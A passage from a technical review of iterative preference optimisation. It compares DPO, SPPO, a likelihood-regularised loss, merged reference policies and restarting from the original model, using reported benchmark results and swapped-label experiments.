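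Part of that imbalance comes from the choice of scale. DPO's gradients with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. If a model could adjust every answer separately, a step on one pair would always raise the winner's probability. Overlap between answers is therefore necessary for the winner's probability to fall, and Yan and colleagues also cite shared tokens in explaining this decline.

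The researchers illustrate the effect with a small network that chooses among ten answers to each of four prompts. Four of the answers appear as winners, four as losers, and two never appear in training. The winners' probability first rises and later falls, while the probability of the two unseen answers increases. They say this model exaggerates the effect because it trains on the same few examples repeatedly, whereas DPO on a real model usually makes about one pass over its data.

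Yan and colleagues also trained two Baichuan2 models on maths problems, with answers either from the model itself or from elsewhere. GPT-4 marked solutions to problems from two test sets on a scale from 1 to 5. When both answers in each pair came from the model being trained, the 13-billion-parameter model's share of solutions with full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1%. When both came from elsewhere, it fell to 26.8%. The 33-billion-parameter model's share rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own answers and to 46.6% with answers from elsewhere. They found that the probability of the rejected answers fell most slowly when both answers came from the model. SPPO and the iterative DPO runs on Mistral also trained on the current model's own answers, so this problem should be mildest in those runs.

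### Separate targets and an added likelihood term

SPPO's loss, given earlier, has a separate target for each answer. Let a and b be the log-ratios of the winner and loser, each divided by η. If the preference model is certain about the winner, and only the two answers are available for estimating win rates, the loss for the pair becomes

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \Big(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2 + \Big(b+\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

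The loss is zero only when a is ½ and b is −½, so a drop in the winning answer's probability raises the loss even if the gap between winner and loser keeps widening. Wu and colleagues consider this especially important when each prompt has only one pair of answers. They cite earlier work in which DPO lowered the losing answers' probability but barely changed the winners'.

With η = 1,000, however, a target of ½ means a log-ratio of 500, again far out of reach. At the start of a round, SPPO's loss pushes the weights in the same direction as DPO's. If the winner's log-ratio then fell by 10, SPPO's upward push on it would grow by only 2%, so the separate targets probably make little difference in one short round. When SPPO estimates win rates from five answers, it can even push the loser down harder than it pushes the winner up; if the winner's rate is 0.7 and the loser's is 0.1, the initial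 push on the loser is twice as strong.

Wu and colleagues argue from the form of the loss, so it is uncertain whether the winning responses became more likely under SPPO in practice. SPPO's first-round score fell by 0.19 less than their iterative DPO run's, a difference small enough to be measurement error.

A more direct way to protect winners is to reward the model for giving them a high probability. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use the loss

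$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} - c\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

where |y_w| is the winner's length in tokens and c, which they set to 1, controls the weight of the new term. They tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on about 7,500 maths problems from the GSM8K training set. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to every problem, and each pair contained a solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer.

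The model's accuracy on the GSM8K test was 55.6% before training. One round of ordinary DPO raised it to 61.8%, while one round on the same pairs with the added term raised it to 73.1%. The log-probability gap between winners and losers widened in both runs, but the winners' average log-probability fell with ordinary DPO and rose with the added term.

The comparison is good evidence that the added term helps when answers can be checked during training. It doesn't show that falling likelihood causes falling scores, because ordinary DPO also improved accuracy by 6.2 points while the winning responses became less likely. NVIDIA used a similar term in Nemotron-4's DPO stage, and the model's MT-Bench score still dropped slightly.

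Pang and colleagues found no dip over four rounds that used the same prompts. Accuracy was 73.1% after the first round, then rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. A single round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%, so building on the previous model helped more than collecting more pairs from the starting model. Knowing the correct final answers also removes most ranking errors, so the changes that accumulated over these rounds were mostly useful.

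### Using a merged model as the reference

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested whether a different reference policy could prevent scores from falling in later rounds. They ran three rounds on Llama-3.2-3B, using about 12,000 training examples from Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness. After the first round, they formed new preference pairs by scoring the current policy's answers with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. They deliberately swapped the winner and loser in 10% of pairs.

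For its reference policy, TPMM-DPO averages the weights of all the models so far:

$$\theta^* = \sum_t m_t\,\theta^{(t)}$$

Here θ^(t) contains the weights of the model from round t, including the starting model, and the shares m_t add up to one. The method chooses the shares so that the merged model favours winning responses over losing ones. An extra term keeps any one model's share from getting close to one.

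In length-controlled comparisons with GPT-4.1-nano, iterative DPO reached a win rate of 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. The third-round model reached 31.6% when the reference policy was an equally weighted average of the earlier models, and 38.8% when the weights were learned. In this set-up, the choice of reference policy had a large effect on the final model, and the drop in the third round was avoidable.

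But the fall occurred when the labels were deliberately wrong. Fu and Xue also varied the share of swapped labels and measured how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred each model's answers to those of the supervised starting model.

| Swapped labels | DPO, round 1 (%) | DPO, round 2 (%) | DPO, round 3 (%) | Merged reference, round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
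| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Without swapped labels, iterative DPO improved in every round, so the results don't show that using the latest model as the reference normally causes scores to fall.

The table also provides a rough test of the argument about errors. Swapping a fraction p of the labels leaves 1 − 2p of the average signal. With 70% swapped, the signal has the wrong sign, so the same error recurs every round and the win rate falls further each time, as the argument predicts. With 50% swapped, no signal is left, and the win rate declines only slightly. With 10% swapped, four fifths of the signal remains and the swaps are random, so the argument predicts slower progress, but Fu and Xue measured a fall in the third round.

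The drop in the table at 10%, from 61.5% to 59.7%, is close to the standard error of about 1.6 points for a win rate on 1,000 prompts. But the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts also fell, from 57.4% to 51.1%, and UltraRM's average score for the main test answers fell from 0.621 to 0.589. UltraRM had also ranked the training answers before the swaps, so reward hacking should have raised its score. The model seems to have become worse even by the standard of its own preference model. Random swaps may do more damage in later rounds than the simple sum implies, for example because the policy's answers have become more alike.

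Merging also helped when no labels were swapped, so undoing the effects of wrong labels can't be its only benefit. Its lead in the third round was 6.9 points with no swaps, 8.7 with 10% of labels swapped and 5.7 with 30%.

One possible reason is that merging shortens the total distance the model moves. For models that are close together, averaging weights roughly averages their log-probabilities. Suppose each round adds one unit of reward to the exponent and the reference is an equal average of all earlier models. The second round then starts from a reference at 0.5 units and ends at 1.5, and the third ends at about 1.8, instead of 3 without merging. APO extrapolates beyond the latest model, while merging moves the reference back towards earlier ones. Fu and Xue did not compare merging with simply increasing β, which would also shorten the distance.

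### Continuing from the last model or starting again

Another way to limit drift is to restart each round from the original model. If that model is also the reference policy, the exponent contains only the latest round's reward, and earlier rounds can affect the result only through the training data. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

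In one experiment, a model was first given a trait, such as superstitious optimism about luck, then trained in repeated cycles of DPO. In each cycle, the previous cycle's model wrote the preferred answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4o mini scored how strongly the answers showed the trait on a scale from 1 to 100.

Traits grew stronger under a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, and in some runs they became extreme. They mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, but the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

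This is the best direct evidence that a small bias can accumulate over repeated updates. However, the experiment builds in the recurring error, because the newer model's answer is always treated as the better one. A real preference model would sometimes reject an exaggerated answer. Roe and colleagues also used only 12 questions per trait and did not run chat benchmarks, so their results don't show how far a benchmark score would fall.

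The study found a form of damage that a judge can partly miss. In one of its DPO examples, the judge's coherence score fell only a little, but the average sentence length had collapsed by the fourth cycle. A model's style could change sharply over several rounds while a judge's average score stayed nearly level.

Their results match Wolf and colleagues' simulation, in which restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. But restarting also discards useful changes. Pang and colleagues' second round gained almost five points by building on the first, so restarting makes the most sense when the rankings contain errors that are likely to recur.

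In SPPO's first round, the only earlier model is the starting model, so restarting or using a merged reference would have made no difference. Accumulated drift can help explain a fall in the second or third round, but SPPO's first-round drop happened within a single set of updates.
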